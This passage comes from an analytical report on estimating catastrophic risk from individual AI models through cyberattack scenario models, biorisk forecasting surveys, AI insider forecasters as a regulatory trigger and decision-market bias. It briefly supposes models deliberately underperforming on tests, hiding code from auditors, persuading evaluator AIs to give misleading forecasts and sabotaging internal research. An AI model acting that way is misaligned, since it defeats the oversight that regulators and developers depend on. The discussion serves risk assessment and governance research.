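The SaferAI team developed its method on cyberattacks. The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. Standard lists of all three gave 560 combinations. The team dropped implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets. It favoured those that had been common in the past and added a few novel elements.

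Next, the team splits each scenario into four factors:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success usually needs to be split further. If an attacker has to complete every step, the probabilities multiply. If either of two independent routes is enough, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Finer steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But when a team lists the ways to complete a step one by one, it leaves out some that an expert estimating the broad step would have allowed for.

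The team then estimates every factor for a world without AI, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review. To test the review, it sent twelve probabilities to one cybersecurity expert, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

To account for AI, the team matches each step with a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and ranks the tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal gang is to succeed in developing a certain kind of malware if it has access to an AI model that can solve coding tasks no harder than a given one. They repeat the estimate for about five levels of difficulty. Joining the answers gives a curve that converts any model's test score into a probability. Each expert estimates alone,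 discusses the results with the others and then revises. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of results that the team can use to estimate the chance that annual damage exceeds a given sum. Because each run uses only one expert's ranges, an expert who is pessimistic about every step produces some very high totals.

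Small changes in several factors can produce a large change in the result. Suppose 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $2 million, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120, the attempts per gang to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the total rises to $288 million, although none of the factors has doubled.

### What the experts estimate

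Members of a forecasting panel have to judge how the whole field will develop and how society will respond. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged how much harm entire categories of risk would cause. An expert working on a scenario model instead estimates one parameter at a time, such as the chance that an intruder inside a network can move to other machines. Because the question specifies what the AI can do and assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the expert needs no view on when AI will surpass people or whether governments will restrain it. Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is about those two questions. The modelling team can also see which parameter two experts disagree about and run an experiment on it.

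Building a figure from scenarios also multiplies errors. In a chain of seven uncertain steps, overestimating each probability by a tenth nearly doubles the result (1.1⁷ = 1.95). Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate different steps, and then the product doesn't describe any attack that could happen. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field at risk, and few people do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, records doubts about whether expert elicitation suits knowledge this technical and new.

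Murray and colleagues tried replacing human experts with a language model that played five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups. When the team gave it two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, its estimates of AI's effect differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but their estimates could still be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that some participants were concerned about the lack of evidence that such estimates are valid. It also reports a strong desire to test them, because human experts are scarce and expensive.

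### Nine models of cyberattack

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, including phishing, data theft, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and attacks by more capable groups. They used the scenario models to estimate how much AI changes the overall risk, and divided the change into three kinds of *uplift*, or help to attackers: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to reach larger and better defended victims.

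For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the largest gains were in getting into the network and running malicious code there. One of the ransomware models also predicts that once AI systems have mastered a benchmark called BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both locks a victim's data and threatens to publish it. Outsiders could check this prediction, because Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. They caution that a rise would be hard to attribute to one level of AI ability because AI and cybercrime are both changing so fast.

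A panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies. All nine models measure economic damage, so none gives the probability of a catastrophe with mass deaths.

### A cyber example in dollars

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on this method to compare the limits that different companies set for their models. They define the expected harm from each route *j* as

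*E*(*H*ⱼ) = *N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm per success. They subtract the harm without AI from the harm with AI, add up the differences across all routes, and multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface.

Their cyber example starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cause $4 million in losses each, or $100 billion in total. They then assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed, for another $12 billion in losses. The 60% comes from a test in which Claude Mythos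 Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs.

| Type of attack, from least to most sophisticated | Annual harm without AI ($ billion) | Added by a publicly available model like Mythos Preview ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | 120 | 26.40 |
| Email fraud and ransomware against smaller companies | 140 | 23.25 |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 150 | 18.00 |
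| Attacks on hardened organisations and software suppliers | 60 | 0.24 |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole nations | 30 | 0.01 |
| Total | 500 | 67.90 |

Anterola and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration. They chose the inputs for each kind of attack themselves and adjusted the no-AI figures to add up to $500 billion. They didn't run the simulations that the SaferAI method calls for, so they give no range for the $67.9 billion.

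Only the third row depends on how the model performed in the simulated attack. The other $49.9 billion would remain even if the model had failed every run. The total for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two runs of ten, would be $55.9 billion, so a threefold difference in the success rate changes the total by about a fifth. This is a serious weakness in a figure meant to describe one model's risk.

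The 60% is uncertain, because six successes in ten runs are compatible with true rates from about 26% to 88%, and an earlier evaluation had reported three in ten. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, most of them taken from the SaferAI scenario for smaller companies, gives 8.4%, a seventh of the test figure. Anterola and colleagues describe this gap as an open question. Using 8.4% would reduce the third row to $2.5 billion and the total to $52.4 billion.

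Two assumptions about who uses the AI matter more. The first is that the 60% success rate applies only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, ransomware against large companies would add $32 billion in harm instead of $12 billion. The second is that defenders don't use AI. If they did, and it prevented three-quarters of the added harm in the first two rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

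The type of release has the largest effect. Publishing the model for anyone to download and modify doubles the added harm to $135.8 billion, while adding safety filters to the public interface reduces it to $39.3 billion. Restricting access to vetted customers cuts it to $0.32 billion, and keeping the model inside the company cuts it to less than $0.01 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare these results with $1 billion a year, a reference point taken from California's SB 53, although the law's threshold applies to a single incident. The added harm from public release exceeds $1 billion whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. The result for vetted customers depends on assumed factors, which range from 0.1% of public exposure for the least capable attackers to 9% for the most capable. But auditors could measure whether safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access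 allows, which is the level the calculation requires to bring the added harm below $1 billion.

The $67.9 billion is also not the model's marginal risk, because it is measured against a world without AI rather than one with other companies' AI.

An expected cost in dollars also doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. The costliest event in the example is an attack on a whole nation that does $10 billion in damage, and the assumed figures imply 1.2 such attacks a year without any AI. No event in the example comes close to the 800 million deaths in the Forecasting Research Institute's question. To test a rating of "very low", analysts would need scenarios that end in a catastrophe as the developer defines it. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total where rare, extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

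### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues applied the same steps to biological weapons but concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold. Cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident records, whereas sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no data on how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they cause. Experts can still estimate these quantities, but nobody can check the estimates against outcomes.

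Biological attacks also lack a suitable test. For cyberattacks, the simulated network covers most of an attack from beginning to end, and the best models still sometimes fail it. The biological tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and some are already too easy for the best models. They are less informative about the stages that require materials and practical skill. Because the probabilities of success at each stage multiply, help with knowledge may not change the overall chance much. AI that turned a 50% chance of success at one stage into a certainty would only double the overall chance, and if a practical stage stayed at one in a thousand, the overall chance could not exceed one in a thousand.

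Anterola and colleagues find that only partly reassuring. Some stages have several alternative routes, and if three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Automation may also weaken the practical barriers. A series of trials at Anthropic comes closest to testing the whole process. Participants' written plans scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the apparent rise and fall may be due to chance.

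A threshold could eventually require stronger safeguards if, for example, simulations showed that AI could plausibly double the chance of success, mostly at the practical stages. Those simulations would need expert estimates for each stage, which do not exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biology specialists produced a figure by asking directly for the annual chance of an epidemic. A panel can supply a figure when a scenario model can't, but that figure doesn't show which stage the experts think AI would change.

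### Routes that nobody modelled

The total leaves out every route to harm that analysts did not model, however carefully they estimate each step. Nine scenarios are a small selection from 560 combinations, which only cover cyberattacks. Analysts usually allow for unmodelled routes with a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm happens in some other way. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and don't claim to have included every path. They had hoped for a total that could be compared with society's tolerance for risk, but found that credible estimates needed so much detail that they had to give up breadth.

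Their selection also favours attacks that have happened before. They think this may be justified over the next twelve months, when wholly new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but much less so for a catastrophe on a scale that AI has never caused. A single error could also make every estimate based on a model's test scores too low, such as testers failing to draw out its full abilities or the model deliberately underperforming.

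One reply is that each scenario can represent a wider group. Murray and colleagues propose working out how a scenario relates to its group, translating a general risk limit into a limit for that scenario, and then checking whether the safeguards keep the risk below it. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe from a model, and analysts believe that one scenario accounts for a fifth of the model's total risk. The scenario's limit would be 1 in 50,000. But if the scenario really accounts for only 2%, a developer could meet that limit exactly while the total risk was 1 in 1,000, ten times what the regulator allows. The method has the same weakness as dividing a total from above, because it requires knowing the scenario's share of a total that nobody has measured.

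*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) aims to widen the list of scenarios. It distinguishes events that have happened, events that people have imagined, and events that nobody has imagined yet. One group writes a detailed story of a possible catastrophe. A separate group, with experience of insurance, estimates its probability and the losses, while also learning from real events. The organisers combine the estimates, publish the story with the revised risk, and start again with a new story. Each round should move some events from the unimagined to the imagined. Carpenter and colleagues see value in keeping the two groups independent. One plausible reason is that writers who have spent weeks on a story may overestimate its probability.

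Their precedent is the American terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, but not the likelihood of such an attack. For AI catastrophes, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses. A very specific scenario will also almost certainly not happen exactly as written, so the second group has to decide how many similar events it represents, which again requires knowing how the scenario relates to those events. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't eliminate this deep uncertainty. The process can still catch omissions, and it may improve on current practice, since Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

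### Subtracting the scenarios from a forecast

A field-wide forecast is supposed to include routes that nobody has modelled. Subtracting the modelled risk from it might therefore show how much the scenarios leave out:

omitted risk = field-wide forecast − total of the modelled scenarios

Both figures would have to cover the same outcome, the same period and every developer's models. The existing cyber models don't meet these conditions, so this example is hypothetical. It uses the annual hazards up to 2030 implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts. It also assumes that a full set of scenarios adds up to 0.05% a year, and that this figure could be too high or too low by a factor of two.

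| Omitted risk per year | Scenarios total 0.025% | Scenarios total 0.05% | Scenarios total 0.10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress (0.018%) | −0.007% | −0.032% | −0.082% |
| No assumption about progress (0.067%) | 0.042% | 0.017% | −0.033% |
| Rapid progress (0.22%) | 0.195% | 0.170% | 0.120% |

In the middle cell, the omitted risk is 0.017%. Raising the scenario total by a tenth, to 0.055%, reduces the omitted risk by 29%, and raising the total by about a third eliminates it. A twofold error would be small for this field, given that two estimates of the same probability in the cyber example differ by a factor of seven.

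A risk can't be negative, so a negative result would show that the two figures are incompatible, but not why. The forecasters might be too optimistic, or the modellers might be too pessimistic or have counted the same harm twice, for instance by treating the theft of passwords and the ransomware attack that relies on them as separate routes.

The result is more stable when the scenarios cover only a small part of the risk. If they add up to 0.001%, the omitted risk is 0.066%, and doubling the scenario total lowers it only to 0.065%. But the omitted risk is then almost the same as the panel's original forecast, with all of its uncertainty, so it adds little. Even a reliable figure for the omitted risk would describe the whole field, not one model.

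Organisers could avoid the subtraction by giving each forecaster the list of modelled scenarios and asking what share of their forecast comes from anything not on it. The answers would still be guesses about events nobody has described, but they could not be negative, and they would show how much forecasters disagree about what the list leaves out.

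## The case for asking panels about a named deployment

Dividing a field-wide forecast and adding up scenarios both derive a per-model figure from answers to other questions. Organisers could instead ask forecasters how likely a stated harm is if a named company releases a particular model on stated terms. None of the large panels has asked this. The answer could mislead, because a company decides what to release partly on evidence that forecasters haven't seen.

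### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that governments use such forecasts to decide when to intervene. Many existing proposals call for stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability. Abaluck objects that demonstrated abilities may be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change that nobody measured. A forecast could prompt governments to act earlier.

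Under his plan, a government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models. These evaluators have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each separately estimates the probability of specific events, such as a biological disaster, over the next one, three, six and twelve months if a developer's work goes ahead as planned. If a probability passes a set level, the regulator pauses further development and people carry out an audit. Development resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

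Abaluck wants every question to be precise enough for a prediction market, where people bet on future events and someone must be able to rule on who won. He illustrates his five-part template with a hypothetical OpenAI model called GPT-7.

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI opens GPT-7 to software developers generally before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
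| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people |
| Horizon | By 1 June 2029 |
| Scope | Deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role | The attackers' use of GPT-7 is a but-for cause of the disaster, or contributes substantially to it |

The causal role ties the forecast to one model, since an attack planned entirely with a competitor's system would not count. The example counts GPT-7 as having that role if it is either a but-for cause, without which the disaster would not have happened, or a substantial factor. If the attackers could have had the same help elsewhere, GPT-7 would not be a but-for cause, but it could still be a substantial factor, much like a model that "materially contributes" to harm under California's SB 53. The forecast could therefore be far higher than GPT-7's marginal risk.

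The example would need two changes before it could test a developer's rating. It assumes a release without enhanced safeguards, but ratings such as Anthropic's take the company's safeguards into account. It also has a fixed end date, so a model released on 1 January 2028 would have seventeen months to contribute to a disaster, while one released at the end of May would have twelve. Counting from the release date would give every model the same period.

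### AI forecasters with inside access

Abaluck chose AI forecasters partly because they can revise their estimates whenever new information arrives. They can also cover more events than prediction markets, which need enough traders on every question. The other main reason is that they could be given access to companies' confidential information. They would run on secure computers with no outgoing connection and release only probabilities, along with sealed explanations for the regulator, because a forecaster built on one company's model could otherwise leak a rival's secrets to that company.

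In his analysis, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than proven superforecasters. He would therefore also collect forecasts from human superforecasters, though less often, until the evaluators match the superforecasters' accuracy. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also suggested using human forecasting specialists as a partial substitute for experts in the field at risk.

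Catastrophes are too rare to provide a track record, so Abaluck would use the same template to test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as the release dates of new models, the test scores of unreleased ones, and security incidents that fall short of disaster. Success would show that inside information helps predict those events, but it would be weaker evidence that it helps predict mass death, which depends on attackers and public health systems as well as on the developer's code.

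Developers, or the models themselves, might hide information to avoid a pause. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties for companies that do so, but doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code. The assessed models might also persuade the evaluators to give misleading forecasts. He would reduce that risk by using evaluators of different origins and keeping their identities from the developers.

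He leaves the level of risk that would trigger a pause to later analysis, though he says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. He suggests that the headline number might be the highest of the separate risks. That could understate the overall danger considerably. With five independent risks of 2% each, the headline number would be 2%, but the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.6%.

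### The 2025 study of biological risk

The closest experiment so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 survey of biology specialists, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Participants forecast the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their forecasts under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if the models acquired certain abilities. Of the 46 experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

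The 1.5% applied, for instance, if the models matched the best of five teams of virologists in early 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The forecasts rose by similar amounts for several other abilities, and the generalist forecasters' answers were close to the experts'.

Participants also considered a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were in place. The first was for AI companies to keep their leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's restrictions. The second was for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, they removed about nine-tenths of the rise. AI companies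 control only the first, so the fall to 0.4% is not an estimate of what a single developer's safeguards would achieve.

The condition about the virology test was met before the study was published. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. A later survey casts doubt on whether this raised the experts' forecast to 1.5%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some time after August 2025. The respondents' median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

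The two panels had different members, and some in the later one may not have heard about o3 or may have thought the test unimportant. The first panel may also have taken the condition to imply more than the test result. Someone who expects AI to pass a test in the 2030s but is told to suppose it passes by early 2026 will probably imagine AI advancing much faster in every respect. Part of the rise to 1.5% could come from those other advances.

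The later survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After seeing these results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of an outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

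Parry and colleagues then asked the panelists to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A trial result is a better condition for a forecast than a score on a written test, because the trial measures how much the models change what people can do. A developer could run such a trial on its own model before release.

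### From a date to a capability to a model

A forecast that depends only on a date covers every model that anyone might have built by then. The slow and rapid scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9 narrow this down a little, but they still describe the whole field. Testers can find out within weeks whether a particular model has a given capability. Forecasters who assume a model has the capability no longer need to guess when AI will acquire it, a question on which experts differ by decades.

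GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts a hypothetical test result into an annual risk. It supposes a test finds that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. If a study of the practical side of an attack also gave significant results, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The calculation draws on historical cases and expert judgement. Experts and forecasters who reviewed it gave similar ranges, all very uncertain.

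A forecast that depends on a capability still doesn't give the risk from a particular model. Once o3 had matched the virologists, the condition was met, and it would stay met whether or not another company released a model with the same score. The 1.5% would apply equally to the first such model, which might add a good deal of risk, and the tenth, which might add almost none. To isolate the risk from one release, the question must also specify who can use the model, what safeguards it has and what other systems are available.

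### When a conditional forecast misses the effect of release

Even a question about a named release can produce the wrong number for a decision, for the same reason as the earlier question about the economy under the Democrats. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight's blog post on using prediction markets to make decisions, distinguishes between observing a condition and causing it. P(death | high vitamin D) is the chance of death among people observed to have high vitamin D levels, who also tend to be thinner and richer, while P(death | do(high vitamin D)) is the chance of death if someone intervenes to make the level high.

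A company's decision to release a model is similar, because it depends on what the company knows. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The company's private tests are good but not perfect, so it releases 90% of benign models and 20% of dangerous ones. Over the following year, release carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe if the model is benign and 1% if it is dangerous. The company then releases 83% of its models (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), and only 2.4% of those are dangerous. The two risks are

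risk given release = (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1%) / 0.83 = 0.034%

risk if release were imposed = 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%

The conditional forecast is less than a third of what the risk would be if someone ordered the company to release the model regardless of its test results. The gap between the two numbers depends on how selective the company is.

| Chance of releasing a benign model | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Share of released models that are dangerous | Risk given release | Risk if release were imposed |
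|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.010% | 0.109% |
| 90% | 20% | 2.4% | 0.034% | 0.109% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.8% | 0.068% | 0.109% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.109% | 0.109% |
| 50% | 90% | 16.7% | 0.175% | 0.109% |

In the last row, the company is more willing to release dangerous models than benign ones. That could happen without ill will if the most capable models are both the most dangerous and the most profitable.

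Comparing the risk given release with the risk given no release can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose a model that stays inside the company carries a tenth of the risk it would carry if released. In the original example, imposing release rather than no release would then raise the risk from 0.011% to 0.109%. But nearly half of the models that the company holds back are dangerous, so the risk is 0.048% given no release and only 0.034% given release, and a careless reader might conclude that releasing the model makes the world safer.

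For someone who knows only that the company chose to release its model, 0.034% is the correct probability. But the forecast is low only because the forecasters trust the company to hold back most dangerous models, so citing it as evidence that the company's judgement is sound would be circular.

Abaluck's rule for ending a pause has a related problem. If evaluators know that the regulator will let work resume only after a reassuring audit, then on the first day of the pause, before any audit, they should already forecast a low risk given resumption. The regulator could avoid this by asking about the risk if work resumed the next day, whatever an audit might later find. Abaluck agrees that forecasts of what each possible intervention would change are in principle more useful for decisions. He prefers to use conditional forecasts as an alarm, which can show that some action is needed but not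 which one, because the effect of an intervention depends heavily on its details.

### Remedies from decision markets

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, where people bet on what will follow from each option and the organisers cancel bets on options that nobody chooses. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traces the bias to new information that may come out after traders set the prices and then influence the decision.

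Dynomight gave an example with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Only the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. A trader should still pay more for coin B, because if traders learn before the market closes that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get the money back. Someone later ran this as a real market and, a day before it closed, revealed which kind coin B was. Until then, traders had bid its price far above coin A's.

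A forecaster is in the same position as that trader if the company's final safety tests come after the forecast and before the decision. If the tests go badly, the company won't release the model and nobody will score the forecast about release. Hanson recommends setting prices just before a decision, at an announced time. If the date is uncertain, he would break the choice into steps, each with the option to wait. For an AI model, that means asking the panel after the tests and including delay among the options.

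Timing doesn't help if the company has information that forecasters never see. In that case, Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* recommends showing the information to traders or letting the people who have it trade. Hanson also argues that serious bias is rare, because it arises only when decisions rest on information that prices don't reflect. AI releases are a likely exception, because developers keep much of their safety evidence private. Abaluck's evaluators would see the same evidence as the company, so they would reduce the bias as well as improve the forecasts.

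*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a neutral and fully informed trader can gain by causing a worse decision. Suppose a panel puts the risk at 0.1% if a company delays its model and 1% if it releases the model. The estimate for delay is correct, but the true risk of release is 0.3%. The regulator will choose the option with the lower forecast and pay forecasters for improving the estimate for that option. A forecaster who truthfully reports 0.3% for release earns nothing, because the regulator still chooses delay and the estimate for delay was already right. If she reports 0.09% instead, the regulator chooses release, the more dangerous option, and she expects to be paid because 0.09% is closer to the true risk than 1% was.

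Random decisions remove this incentive. As *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) reports, Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a decision market always rewards honesty only if it makes the decision at random and gives every option some chance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain how the payments work. If an option has probability *φ* of being chosen, the organisers multiply the payment for forecasts about it by 1/*φ*. An option with a 1% chance pays a hundred times as much on the rare occasions when it comes up. A forecaster's expected payment is then

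*φ* × (1/*φ*) × score = score

The probability cancels out, so forecasters earn the same on average as they would if the organisers were certain to try every option. They therefore have no reason to influence which option is chosen.

The drawback is that organisers must sometimes choose an option that looks worse on the forecasts, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. In the earlier example, the models that the company holds back would carry an average risk of 0.48% if released, fourteen times that of the models it releases. A regulator is unlikely to release such models at random to improve a forecast. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* includes a suggestion to randomise very rarely and raise the stakes to compensate, for instance by randomising one decision in a thousand and multiplying the stakes by a thousand when that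 happens. Organisers would then have to choose the worse option less often, but leading developers make so few major releases that a one-in-a-thousand case might never occur.

Holding back models at random is safer than releasing them at random. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests that organisers randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise accept. If a regulator did this with models that a company had approved for release, the models it held back and the models it let through would be equally likely to be dangerous (2.4% in the example). Comparing forecasts for the two groups would then isolate the effect of release, provided that the questions referred only to approved models. The comparison would not show whether the company was right to approve those models.

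*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* offers a way to avoid randomising decisions. Organisers reward forecasts of an outcome they can observe whatever they decide, so the payment doesn't depend on the decision. For an AI model, they could reward predictions of how many novices succeed in a laboratory trial or how many dangerous requests get past the filters. Someone would still have to judge what those results imply for the chance of a catastrophe.

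Survey organisers can also ask what would follow if someone imposed the release, and tell forecasters to ignore what the company's choice would reveal. A market can't be used for this question because it pays out on what happens, so it can only cover what will follow if the company does release its model. Nobody could score the survey answers directly, but forecasts of a rare catastrophe can't be scored within a useful time anyway. The main danger is that forecasters misunderstand the instruction. Organisers could check for this by giving them a practice problem with a known answer, like the one with the 0.034% and 0.109%.

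### A question set for one model

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Kestrel 3 and rates its catastrophic risk as very low. Before the panel begins, the company would have to define "catastrophic", for example as at least a million deaths, and "very low", for example as less than 0.01% a year. Otherwise it could call almost any answer from the panel consistent with its rating.

The panel would use the company's threshold and list of causes, and would state whether cyberattacks and honest errors count. The year would begin on the planned release date in every question, even those that assume no release. Unless told otherwise, forecasters would assume that an outside order imposes a question's condition, regardless of what the company's tests have found.

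| Comparison | What forecasters estimate | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Release or no release | The chance that AI from any developer causes a catastrophe within the year, if the company releases Kestrel 3 and if it shelves the model completely | The model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems |
| Release or delay | The same chance if the company uses Kestrel 3 only internally for the first six months | Waiting would not make the world safer |
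| Imposed or chosen release | The same chance if the company itself decides to release the model | The company would hold back a dangerous model |
| Safeguards as stated or failed | The chance that Kestrel 3 causes a catastrophe within the year, if its safeguards work as the company describes and if they fail in a specified way | The remaining risk is low because the safeguards work |
| Later harm | The chance that Kestrel 3 does something during the year without which a catastrophe between then and 2050 would not happen | The risk of sabotage is very low |
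| New model or old | How many times as likely Kestrel 3 is to cause a catastrophe within the year as Kestrel 2 would be if the company kept selling that instead | The new model is as safe as the old one, or only slightly riskier |
| Industry-wide | The chance of an AI catastrophe within the year if every developer had models and practices like this company's | Absolute risk is low, in Anthropic's sense of the word |

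"No release" has to mean that the company stops using the model internally too. Otherwise Kestrel 3 could still tamper with research inside the company, and the comparison would measure only the effect of giving outsiders access.

One forecaster might put the chance of an AI catastrophe within the year at 0.100% if the company releases Kestrel 3, 0.099% if it delays the release by six months, and 0.097% if it shelves the model. The marginal risk of releasing the model is 0.003 percentage points, which is below the company's 0.01%, and the delay would reduce the year's risk by 0.001 points. If the same forecaster put the industry-wide risk at 0.04%, the company could truthfully call its marginal risk very low, but not its absolute risk. The organisers should do these subtractions for each forecaster before taking the median.

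The safeguards question needs a specific failure. Anthropic's filters went unused on its contractors' platforms for almost a year, so the panel could assume a similar gap on one of Kestrel 3's platforms. The cause should be something like a random technical fault. If forecasters imagined a careless company, they would raise their estimates for other reasons too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.01% risk if the safeguards work, 0.5% if they fail and a 5% chance that they fail. The overall risk is

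0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 0.5% = 0.0345%

More than 70% of that comes from the possibility of failure. The company's rating would be roughly right for the safeguards it described, but too low for those it is likely to have.

Nobody could score the question about later harm for decades, but without it the panel would miss the delayed disasters that a sabotage rating may cover. The organisers should report the answers separately from the one-year figures, because some later disasters would have several causes, and combining the two could count the same disaster against more than one model.

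Organisers could ask the panel all these questions twice, first with only the company's published report and then with its internal evidence. If the risk estimates were much higher the second time, the published report had probably left out something important. If they barely changed, the panel might have correctly guessed what the internal evidence would show, or the evidence might have been too weak to change anyone's mind. The forecasters' written reasons would help show which explanation was right.

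## Whether a panel can detect one model's contribution

Even if a panel answers every question about Kestrel 3 as instructed, its estimates could be too imprecise to test the company's rating. In the conversion example, each of ten equally dangerous models contributed a risk of about 2 in 100,000 a year under rapid progress. Suppose the company claims that figure for Kestrel 3, but the true risk is ten times as high, or 2 in 10,000. The annual hazard for the whole field would then be 0.238% instead of 0.22%.

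Informed people disagree by far more than that. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%, a factor of about 170. Suppose they disagreed by the same factor about Kestrel 3, and the true risk was the geometric mean of their estimates. The concerned camp's estimate would then be about 13 times the true risk and the sceptics' about a thirteenth of it, since 13 × 13 is roughly 170. If the true risk were 2 in 100,000, a panel drawn from the concerned camp would estimate 26 in 100,000 and reject a sound rating. If the true risk were 20 in 100,000, a panel of sceptics would estimate about 1.5 in 100,000 and accept a rating that was ten times too low.

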